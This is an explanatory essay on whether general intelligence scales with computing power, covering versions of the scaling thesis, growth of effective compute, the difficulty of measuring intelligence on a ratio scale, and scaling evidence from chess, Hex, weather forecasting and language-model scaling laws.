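# Does General Intelligence Scale with Computing Power, and What Would That Mean for Superintelligence?

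## The claim that more computing power yields more intelligence

The scaling thesis is the claim that a machine becomes more intelligent as its computing power grows. In its best-known form, the thesis holds that if a machine is given the methods people use to think and do research, its intelligence will rise in proportion to its hardware. A machine that matches a person this year would then be roughly a thousand times as intelligent on a thousand times the hardware. Many forecasts of superintelligence rely on this idea, as do the spending plans of the companies that build AI.

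People use the same words for claims of very different strength. Hardly anyone disputes that a chess program plays better when it has longer to search. It is less certain that a large enough computer would outthink the human species, yet arguments for this stronger claim often include evidence for the weaker one.

### Compute, substrate and two levels of machine intelligence

Compute is the amount of computation that goes into training or running an AI system. Researchers usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks these quantities, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers use training compute to build a model, and the model uses inference compute each time it answers a question or does a task. A developer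 can improve performance by training a bigger model on more data or by letting a finished model work longer on one problem.

Better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations, so counting FLOP alone misses part of the growth. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the usual remedy, which is to measure effective compute, defined as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software. "Software" here includes training data as well as algorithms. If a new method reaches an old score with a third of the operations, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with the new method counts as 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old one. The definition works neatly only if the factor of three holds at every scale, which is doubtful, as discussed below.

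The substrate of a mind is the physical hardware on which its processing runs, such as neurons or chips. Substrate independence means that the same program can run on any sufficiently powerful computer. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, June 2026) lists it among several advantages of digital minds that grow with the hardware, including faster processing, larger working memory, exact copies that keep everything the original has learned, and direct sharing of experience between copies. But substrate independence guarantees only that a mind can be given more hardware. The same program on a chip twice as fast gives the same answers in half the time. For this reason, the philosopher David Chalmers assumes in *The Singularity* (2010) that a gain in speed alone is not a gain in intelligence.

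Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is a system far more capable than people across virtually all of them, but definitions differ on how much more capable it must be. Chalmers requires it to be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Genewein and colleagues define it by output. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They also count a collective of millions of running copies as one system. An organisation of AGIs, none cleverer than a person, might therefore meet their definition, but it is much less clear that it would meet Chalmers's.

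### Four versions of the claim

AI Impacts' *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* puts the underlying question exactly. Suppose that a general AI runs on a quantity of hardware *h* and delivers a measurable performance *p*. Now run roughly the same algorithms on more hardware. What happens to *p*? Four answers are in circulation:

- The weak version: more compute, with the same algorithm, gives better performance. A chess program with ten times as long per move plays better chess.
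- The proportional version: the gains keep pace with the compute. A machine with a thousand times the hardware does research a thousand times as well.
- The threshold version: enough compute brings new kinds of thought. A large model learns to reason in steps from training that would have done nothing for a small one.
- The sufficiency version: compute alone gets there, without new ideas. Today's designs, on enough chips, become superintelligent.

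(The proportional version is a claim about hardware. Chalmers's "proportionality thesis", which comes later, is a claim about how well intelligent machines design other machines.)

The weak version can be true even if any one of the others is false. If *p* = log₂ *h*, for example, every doubling of the hardware adds one point, so the weak version always holds. The proportional version fails, because a thousandfold increase in hardware adds only about ten points. Whether that is a small gain depends on what those points make possible. AI Impacts imagines a case in which each doubling adds twenty IQ points, which looks like steeply diminishing returns, but in which being twenty points above the smartest living human is enough to settle questions on which thousands of scientists have made no progress. Measured in discoveries, the gain from that doubling would be very large.

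Steady improvement does not imply a threshold either. A program that computes the digits of pi produces more digits on a more powerful computer, but it never gains another ability. Thresholds may still exist. Epoch AI makes a plausible case that training on human feedback and training in step-by-step reasoning would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, but matter a great deal at the size of GPT-4 and GPT-5. If that is right, more compute made these training methods useful, but people still had to invent them. This example supports the threshold version of the claim and counts against the version that says compute alone is enough.

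Steady gains from hardware may not be sufficient for human-level general intelligence. The function *p* = 1 − 1/*h*, for example, rises with every unit of hardware but never reaches 1. If human-level general intelligence lies above a given algorithm's ceiling, no number of chips will get that algorithm there. There are practical reasons to worry about such ceilings. Genewein and colleagues, who credit scale with the recent success of AI, point out that brute-force search with more compute fails in virtually every domain that is not a toy, including chess. The breakthroughs came from better search, which used rules of thumb, learned estimates of who is winning, and other ways to reduce the number of futures a program must examine. Chalmers had argued in 2010 that software, not hardware, was the biggest bottleneck to AI.

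Whether the sufficiency version holds also depends on the starting point. Genewein and colleagues think that purely scaling up the training of text predictors, the basic recipe of the last decade, will not produce even AGI. But they find it hard to deny that millions or billions of copies of an AGI, each running orders of magnitude faster, would amount to superintelligence. This second judgement depends on their definition, which lets a collective qualify. Sufficiency can also hold where proportionality fails. Under *p* = log₂ *h* there is no ceiling, so hardware alone can reach any level, though each additional point requires doubling the hardware.

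The popular claim also relies on human methods of thinking, but it needs an argument that these supply whatever hardware lacks. Chalmers's notion of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems, helps to show why. He thinks machine learning is probably extendible, since whoever has a learning algorithm that reaches the human level can improve the algorithm or prolong the learning. Brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a particular brain on a computer, is not obviously extendible, because past a certain point a better emulation is just a more faithful one. An emulation would have human methods in full, and more hardware would let it run faster or in more copies, but a proportional rise in its intelligence would need some further step. Chalmers thinks that fast or numerous emulations could help to find that step.

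### From Good to the laboratories

The statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that people would need to understand more about the human brain or human thought to build the first one. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of prediction, argued in 1985 that AI researchers running on ever faster computers would shorten the time needed to develop the next computer. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in his book *Mind Children* (1988), estimated the computing power of the brain and projected when machines would match it. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge called the expected break in history the "singularity" in 1983, and in 1993 he predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil set out a general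 law of exponential technological progress in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he predicted brain-level processing power for $1,000 by around 2020 and most of the software of intelligence by 2029.

Kurzweil is also the clearest example of the proportional version in popular writing. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his forecast that by 2045 people will multiply their "effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with machines. Still, neither he nor Good held the sufficiency version, since both said that machines need the brain's methods as well as its processing power.

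Today's AI laboratories are investing as if at least the weak version of the claim is true. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its spending in 2025. Epoch AI's *Publications* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in 2023. Spending on this scale makes sense if more compute reliably leads to better products, even if the returns are not proportional. Some of the money also pays for serving customers rather than building more intelligent models.

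### How fast the inputs are growing

If compute were growing at a few per cent a year, the differences between the four versions would be of mostly academic interest. It is growing far faster than that. Genewein and colleagues break the growth into three factors. Better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year. Investment in hardware multiplies by about 2.5 each year. Better algorithms cut the compute that a given result needs to about a third each year. Multiply these and you get

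1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which they round down to 10, one order of magnitude of effective compute a year. Ten such years would make a factor of ten billion. (Without the rounding it would be about 32 billion, so even the small adjustment is worth a factor of three by the end.) They call the estimate conservative, and add that the true rate could be significantly larger or smaller.

Newer hardware figures mostly agree with the earlier ones. In the 5 November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 a year, very close to the DeepMind figure. The same page reports that new compute, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. This resembles the DeepMind figure for investment, but it already includes improvements in the chips, so multiplying it by 1.49 would count those improvements twice.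 The largest training runs have grown faster than the industry as a whole, by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. The relevant growth rate therefore depends on whether the question is about the world's supply of chips or the largest models.

The software factor is much less certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates 5 times a year from one family of Meta's LLaMA models and 4 times from the next, with a 95% interval for the latter of 1 to 10, where 1 would mean no progress. For inference, *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3 times a year after trying to exclude the effects of cheaper hardware and price competition. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, the forecaster Eli Lifland estimates 6.3 times for software and 4.5 times for physical compute. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually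 be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the minimum training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls. The best guess in Epoch AI's literature survey is about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, though its author warns that the guess might change from one day to the next.

The table multiplies some of these rates out. The products and the ten-year totals are simple arithmetic, not forecasts by the people named.

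| Basis | Physical compute per year | Software per year | Effective compute per year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chips sold (Epoch AI), with the DeepMind software figure | 2.5× | 3× | 7.5× | 6 × 10⁸ |
| Genewein and colleagues, before rounding | 3.75× | 3× | 11.25× | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| The same, with the higher software estimate they cite | 3.75× | 6× | 22.5× | 3 × 10¹³ |
| Lifland | 4.5× | 6.3× | 28× | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
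| Largest training runs, with the best guess for software (Epoch AI) | 5× | 10× | 50× | 1 × 10¹⁷ |

The ten-year totals in the first and last rows differ by a factor of more than a hundred million. "An order of magnitude a year" is a reasonable round number for the recent past, but a projection over a decade has almost no precision.

A deeper problem with the product is that its factors may not be independent. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, and compared them with LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target for prediction error and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one, so the better algorithm's advantage grew with the scale of the run. When they extrapolated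 to the training budgets of 2023, two such scale-dependent changes accounted for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The smaller innovations also overlapped. Together with the switch from LSTMs, they gave a 7.9-fold gain, while multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7-fold.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how this could mislead. Suppose researchers make one invention whose advantage grows with compute, and budgets then grow every year. Efficiency measured against the old algorithm will also improve every year, and an observer will mistake this for a steady stream of new inventions. If budgets stopped growing, much of the apparent software progress would stop too. In that case, the threefold gain from algorithms is partly a by-product of growth in hardware and investment, and forecasters cannot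 hold it fixed if they assume that investment slows. As Epoch AI point out, the evidence is weak because the experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the conclusions concern runs of 10²³, so I would not be surprised by a correction in either direction.

 Larger experiments would settle more of this than further argument.

Some consequences of the growth do not depend on any version of the scaling thesis. Genewein and colleagues suppose that investment stops growing and that hardware and algorithms alone cut the cost of a fixed piece of AI work to a quarter each year. A job that costs $1 billion in compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford the work, though the machine doing it would be no more intelligent than before.

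The versions of the claim predict different growth for the most capable systems. If each equal step in capability takes a tenfold increase in effective compute, tenfold growth in compute each year adds one step a year. If capability is proportional to effective compute, it also grows tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues leave open both possibilities and everything in between. The best score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year, while the inputs multiplied. That looks like the first case, but only if a point on the index represents the same amount of intelligence at the top of the scale as at the bottom, so the record so far does not settle the question by itself.

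## What it would mean for one mind to be twice as intelligent as another

Intelligence can rise in proportion to hardware only if one mind can be twice as intelligent as another. A test on which the more capable mind always scores higher only ranks minds, so it isn't enough to show that this is possible.

Temperature illustrates three kinds of scale. Someone without a thermometer can rank ten cups of water from coldest to hottest, which gives an ordinal scale. A Celsius thermometer gives an interval scale because its steps are equal, so the rise from 1 °C to 2 °C is the same as the rise from 2 °C to 3 °C. But 2 °C is not twice as hot as 1 °C, because zero is the freezing point of water. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, so ratios are meaningful too, which makes it a ratio scale. Interval and ratio scales are both cardinal, meaning their numbers carry information beyond the order.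 A claim of proportionality needs a ratio scale. The forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* applies this comparison to AI and argues that researchers do not yet have even an interval scale for capability.

If we know only how machines rank in intelligence, we can't determine the shape of a graph of intelligence against hardware. Suppose that a machine's score *p* equals its hardware *h*. If we report log₂ *p* instead, the score rises by one point each time the hardware doubles. If we report 2 to the power *p*, the score grows exponentially with hardware. All three scores rank the machines in the same order.

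Some human abilities have a natural ratio scale, but intelligence seems closer to those that don't. A person who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, but nobody can say how many times better the footballer Zinedine Zidane was than an average professional. The best footballers do not run ten times as fast as the rest, though their trophies and earnings may differ by a much larger factor.

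### Four measures of intelligence

IQ is based on a ranking. Psychologists give a test to a large sample of people, rank the totals, and fit the ranks to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who does better than 84% of the population gets 115, and someone who does better than about 98% gets 130. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because psychologists built the scale that way. Nobody has shown that the two steps contain equal amounts of intelligence. An IQ of 150 also doesn't make someone 50% more intelligent than a person with an IQ of 100. If psychologists had set the average at 0, the same two people would score 50 and 0. The ranking also stops being meaningful far above the human range. An IQ of 300 is 13.3 standard deviations above the average, which corresponds to about one person in 10⁴⁰, and only about 10¹¹ people have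 ever lived.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), tried to define intelligence without reference to people. Their informal version is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that sends the agent observations and rewards in return for its actions. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The formal score is

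Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where π is the agent and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, which never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

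The weights are meant to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Under this definition, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment and the machine can do nothing else. It scores lower than a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and chooses the action with the highest expected reward, has the maximum score. No computer can run AIXI or calculate any agent's exact score, because no program can compute K in general. The human score is also unknown, and Legg and Hutter wonder whether it is much higher than that of some learning algorithms.

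On this scale, intelligence cannot stay proportional to hardware forever, because the score has a ceiling. No agent can be twice as intelligent as one that already scores more than half of AIXI's maximum. The score otherwise seems to give the ratio scale that proportionality needs, since zero means no reward in any environment and twice the score means twice the weighted reward.

A more serious problem is that K depends on the choice of programming language. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that one can design a language to favor any computable policy, however stupid. In that language, a very short program describes an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. Environments with short programs get most of the weight in the score, so an agent is rated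 as intelligent for following the policy. With a suitable language, AIXI scores close to the minimum and the stupid policy close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective". Their languages are contrived, but no one has found a principled way to choose a natural one.

The weights are also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to simplicity on which they rest. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments need programs longer than 100 bits, yet the few that need 100 bits or less account for nearly the whole score. Scientific research presumably needs a longer program, so the work that people most want from a superintelligence would hardly affect the score. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use the score to support the idea that machine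 intelligence is a continuum on which superintelligence lies well above AGI, and do not apply it literally.

The AI researcher François Chollet objects to measuring skill alone. A developer can buy almost any level of skill at a given task, either by building in knowledge or by supplying unlimited practice, without making a system that copes with anything new. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In outline, each task contributes

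skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

Priors are the relevant information the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives in training. Generalisation difficulty is high when the behaviour that worked best in training needs many changes to work in the test. The full formula averages this over a chosen set of tasks and weights each task by how much people value it. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on the same task, and both start with priors worth 2 units of information. If the first needs 8 units of experience and the second needs 3, the totals are 10 and 5, so the second is twice as intelligent on that task.

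This ratio has a clear meaning only for the tasks and values that someone has chosen. Chollet accepts this. He rejects Legg and Hutter's search for one absolute scale and thinks that researchers should measure general AI against tasks that matter to humans. He does not claim that his definition is the only correct one. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is one sign of it.

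Chollet's formula does not include hardware, because its denominator counts information, not operations. A bigger computer raises the score only if it gets more skill out of the same information. If compute also counted as an input, a machine that needed a thousand times as much compute to double its skill would be rated 500 times less intelligent.

Composite benchmark scores are the measure that AI forecasters use most. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one number per model. The basic equation is

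score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fitted this equation to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

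The fit does not determine a zero or a unit for C. The predicted scores stay the same if we add the same amount to every C and D, or if we multiply every C and D by a constant and divide every α by it. The ratio of two models' C values is therefore meaningless. On the original scale, GPT-5 had a C of 2.65 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 1.81 or 1.97, depending on the version, so GPT-5 was 35% to 46% ahead. Epoch AI now sets the two models at 150 and 130 by convention, which makes the lead 15%.

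The index may still work as an interval scale. Epoch AI treat a rise from 100 to 110 as equal, in theory, to a rise from 140 to 150. This equality depends on the curve they assume between capability and benchmark score. If α is 1, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark takes one unit of capability, and going from 50% to 88% takes two. Other S-shaped curves fit about as well and would space the models differently. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* explains that if each benchmark could have a differently shaped curve, the data would fix only the order of the models. Even that order depends on treating capability as one number. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the equation predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

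These measures disagree about whether a machine becomes more intelligent if it gives exactly the same answers a thousand times faster. Its IQ rises only if the test has a time limit. Its Legg–Hutter score does not change, because the environment there waits for the agent to act. Its efficiency in Chollet's sense stays the same, because it learns no more from each piece of information. Its benchmark scores improve only if it can use the time it saves to get more answers right.

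### A chess engine on three scales

Chess players have a measure on which ratios mean something. In the Elo rating system, a lead of *d* points means odds of 10^(*d*/400), so a player who is 400 points ahead has odds of ten to one. Now imagine an engine that gains 100 points each time its hardware doubles, and that starts level with an opponent whose strength never changes. Leaving draws aside, its results are:

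| Hardware | Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2× | 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 32× | 500 | 17.8 to 1 | 94.7% |
| 1,024× | 1,000 | 316 to 1 | 99.7% |

The gains look logarithmic in Elo points, since 1,024 times the hardware adds only 1,000 points. They look nearly proportional in odds, which have risen about 316-fold. The chance of winning has less than doubled and can hardly rise any further. All three columns describe the same engine playing the same games. If it had gained about 120 points per doubling of hardware instead of 100, its odds would have been exactly proportional to its hardware.

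The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a chess player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the player's strength in the Bradley–Terry model. The odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. Over the years, chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, and therefore roughly exponentially in strength. People who call this progress "only linear" have picked one of two reasonable scales. Ord thinks general measures of AI have the same problem. Even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems by intelligence, they could still disagree about which numbers to assign, and the same systems might show increasing returns on one scale and diminishing returns on another.

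The odds of winning are probably the right scale for the narrow question of who wins. But the best engines now essentially never lose to a human, and few people would conclude that they are millions of times better at chess. Much of their advantage comes from not blundering. The odds are also of little use outside contests. If one model outscores another on coding problems 999 times in 1,000, it does not follow that it is a thousand times better at programming.

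### What survives a change of scale

Some conclusions do not depend on which measure of intelligence is used. Ord considers a measure A and its logarithm, B. If A grows without limit before a certain date, so does B. But growth can be faster than exponential on A and not on B, and a measure with a ceiling, such as a percentage, cannot grow without limit.

The versions of the scaling thesis also differ in what they require of a measure of intelligence. The weak version requires only a ranking, since it doesn't specify how large the gain is. The sufficiency version requires a ranking and a level to reach, such as reliably beating large groups of experts. The threshold version concerns new abilities. Whether a model can do a certain kind of task at all doesn't depend on the units of measurement, though how abrupt the change looks may. Only the proportional version depends on the scale for its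 truth.

The lack of a good scale is therefore a weak argument against superintelligence. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would be disastrous, agree that intelligence is not one simple quantity but point out that humans still far outdo chimpanzees. We can see that difference without knowing how many times more intelligent humans are. The comparison shows that a large gap is possible, but it gives no reason to think that extra hardware alone would create one.

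Ord's most practical warning is about the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It seems to offer a natural ratio scale, because two hours is twice one hour. It also makes progress look far more dramatic than the ECI does. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that the time horizon is close to an exponential function of the capability score. The best models' scores rose roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year, which under the fitted formula corresponds to multiplying the time horizon by 7.6 each year.

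Ord compares the time horizon to the mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a machine runs on average before something goes wrong. A simple model shows why such measures can grow so fast. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of work. It will complete a 69-minute task half the time. If the chance falls to 0.1%, the time horizon rises to about 11.5 hours, and at 0.01% it rises to more than 115 hours. Over the same range, the success rate on one-minute tasks rises from 99% to 99.99%. As the error rate approaches zero, the time horizon goes to infinity, although the system is only approaching perfect reliability.

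For this reason, Ord argues, a system with an infinite time horizon could do the kinds of computer work in METR's tests without failing, however long the task, but would not necessarily be infinitely intelligent. It might still learn slowly from new examples or lack creativity, and another system might solve much harder problems with less compute. Long time horizons are also hard to measure, because METR's tasks take people at most 16 hours, and METR warns against using the current tests to estimate anything longer. In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, already at the edge of what the tests can measure. Hours are a poor unit of capability too. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that if capability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from Anthropic's Claude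 Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would have been a bigger advance than all the progress before it.

### IQ as the logarithm of compute

An informal proposal from 2026 would define intelligence as the logarithm of effective compute and express it on the IQ scale. AI models' success rate on a typical benchmark follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of effective compute, rising from 10% to 90% over roughly a tenfold increase in compute. Modern IQ tests are based on the assumption that a person's chance of answering a question correctly follows the same kind of curve as their IQ rises, and for a typical question it goes from 10% to 90% over about 50 points. If the widths of the two curves are matched, a tenfold increase in effective compute corresponds to about 50 IQ points.

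On this estimate, going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 takes 900 ÷ 50 = 18 tenfold increases, or 18 years of uninterrupted growth if effective compute grows tenfold each year. The stated range of 25 to 100 points per tenfold increase gives 9 to 36 years. Evidence for a lower rate comes from IQ questions that testers kept off the internet, on which the best models' scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in mid-2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. At that pace, going from 100 to 1,000 would take 45 to 60 years. Defenders of the higher estimate reply that AI abilities are uneven, so a model's total score on a test rises more slowly than its success on any one kind of question.

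Critics object that the shape of the curves comes from how people build tests. Designers publish benchmarks that current models have not mastered, and make them hard enough that models will not master them too soon. Scores on a fixed test must also level off as they approach the maximum. The curves might therefore look much the same however fast AI was improving. The reply is that the logarithmic axis still gives the simplest description, because on it the curves are symmetrical and have similar widths, whereas on an ordinary axis they would be lopsided and get wider as compute increased.

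This reply supports the logarithm as a convenient way to draw the graph, but it does not show that each tenfold increase adds the same amount of intelligence. The figure of 50 points is even less well supported. It comes from comparing single IQ questions with whole benchmarks, and designers often mix easy and hard questions in a benchmark to keep it useful for longer, which widens the curve. A better experiment would give people and models of different sizes the same unpublished questions and compare the widths of their curves directly, but apparently nobody has done this properly. "IQ 1,000" is also an extrapolation from a scale that psychologists have checked only up to about 145.

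Even if the proposal is right, the returns to compute depend on how much each IQ point raises a machine's rate of discovery, though supporters tend to conclude that the returns are poor. On the same logarithmic curve for IQ, if every 50 points multiply the rate of discovery by three, a thousand times the compute brings 27 times the discoveries. If every 50 points multiply it by ten, discoveries are exactly proportional to compute. If they multiply it by thirty, a thousand times the compute brings 27,000 times the discoveries.

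The case AI Impacts imagine, in which 20 IQ points per doubling of hardware bring an enormous gain in discoveries, belongs with the last of these. Twenty points per doubling is about 66 per tenfold increase, well within the proposal's range. AI Impacts conclude that we should ask how hardware affects the measures people care about. These differ between uses. An autopilot that is right 99% of the time is useless, and nearly all the value comes from removing the last errors. But a machine that solves one in a hundred great scientific problems could change the world.

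"Twice" has a plain meaning for work whose output can be counted. AI Impacts imagines a machine that does one person's work on hardware that costs as much as a person. If output rises faster than hardware, doubling the hardware gives more than two people's work for the price of two. An employer could check this without measuring the machine's intelligence.

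## How machine performance has changed with computing power

The best records of how performance improves with more computing power come from programs that do one task and have an agreed score. The computing power used by chess programs grew about a hundred-million-fold between 1957 and 2019, and the computing power used for weather forecasting grew even faster. General-purpose models have a much shorter history and no agreed score, so the evidence is weaker for systems closer to general intelligence.

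### Games, forecasts and proteins

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) uses historical records from several fields to fit a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. If the line fits, each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same amount to performance. The last column of the table gives the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for.

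| Task | Data points | Gain from ten times the compute | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature forecast, three days ahead | 22 | error falls by 0.33 °F | 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |

(Protein folding here means predicting a molecule's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Thompson and colleagues went through around 200 publications and found usable computing figures for only five systems, so that row deserves little weight.)

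Chess shows why equal gains take ever more computing power. If each side has ten possible moves, looking four turns ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking two turns further means examining a million, a hundred times as many. In a weather model, doubling the resolution in all three dimensions requires eight times the computation. The US weather service cut the error of its three-day temperature forecasts from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017, while its computing power grew by nearly half every year. The error cannot keep falling by the same amount with each tenfold increase in computing power indefinitely, because nine more increases would bring it to zero, and small errors in the starting measurements grow into large errors in the forecast.

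We cannot cleanly separate the effects of faster hardware and better methods in decades of performance records, because both improved over the same years. Thompson and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in chess strength to computing power and the other 12% to everything else, including better algorithms. That split seems to overstate the role of hardware. They cite an estimate that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 PC would have played at the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov, several years before IBM's Deep Blue reached that level with far more computing power.

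The estimate of how much performance improves with computing power is easier to trust than the estimate of how much past progress came from computing power. Deep Blue's designers expected about 200 Elo points from each tenfold increase in speed, close to the fitted value of 242. The weather service can test the effect of hardware directly by giving a calculation two hours to run instead of the usual one.

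Thompson and colleagues also studied oil exploration, where their estimate of the effect of computing power is much harder to believe. In their fit for BP, a tenfold increase in computing power adds 43 percentage points to the company's drilling success rate. BP's computing power grew 200,000-fold, which would imply a gain of about 228 points on a 100-point scale. This is possible only because the researchers also assume that the success rate would otherwise fall by 14 points every year as the easy sites run out.

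A controlled experiment avoids most of these problems. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, to play the board game Hex. He kept the algorithm fixed and varied the size of the neural network, the length of training and the size of the board, from 3×3 to 9×9. He then ran about 700 million matches between 2,800 saved versions of the players.

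Once a player had begun to improve, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. That is about 150 points per doubling, more than the 120 needed to double the odds of winning. The historical chess programs gained only about 73 points per doubling. A player with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two-thirds of the games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that playing strength also rose as a power of compute in similar experiments with Connect Four and Pentago.

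Jones points out that a very simple game would give almost the same result. Suppose each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two-thirds of the time. Its odds of winning are exactly proportional to its compute, although it never gets better at drawing numbers. Jones does not claim that Hex works this way, but the example shows that a proportional rise in the odds of winning can come from more search alone, so such a rise is weak evidence of deeper thought.

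The experiment also bears on the threshold and sufficiency versions of the scaling thesis. Below a certain amount of training, a player did no better than random, and this minimum grew fourfold with each step up in board size. The compute needed for perfect play grew sevenfold with each step, or about 118,000-fold from the smallest board to the largest. One graphics card could still train a player to near-perfect play on the 9×9 board in about three hours. The sufficiency version is therefore true for small Hex boards, since enough compute, with a big enough network and no new ideas, produces the best possible play, after which more compute adds nothing.

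Jones had wondered whether he would see sudden spikes, which might mean that a player had discovered a key insight. He found none, but warns that this may only be true of games with such simple rules.

### Scaling laws for language models

Developers train language models to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. They measure the error as "loss", the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

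Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls as a power of training compute when developers spend the compute well:

L = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.05,

where L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. With ten times the compute, the loss falls to 10^(−0.05) = 0.89 of its old value, a cut of 11%. Halving it takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times.

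Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind gave a different formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = E + A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and D is the number of training tokens. A and B are constants. E, about 1.69 in their fit, is the loss that remains however large the model and its data become, because nobody can fully predict what people will write next. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. If a developer divides it in the best way between a larger model and more text, the part of the loss above E falls in proportion to C^(−0.15). Ten times the compute then removes about 30% of that part, and about 90 times the compute halves it.

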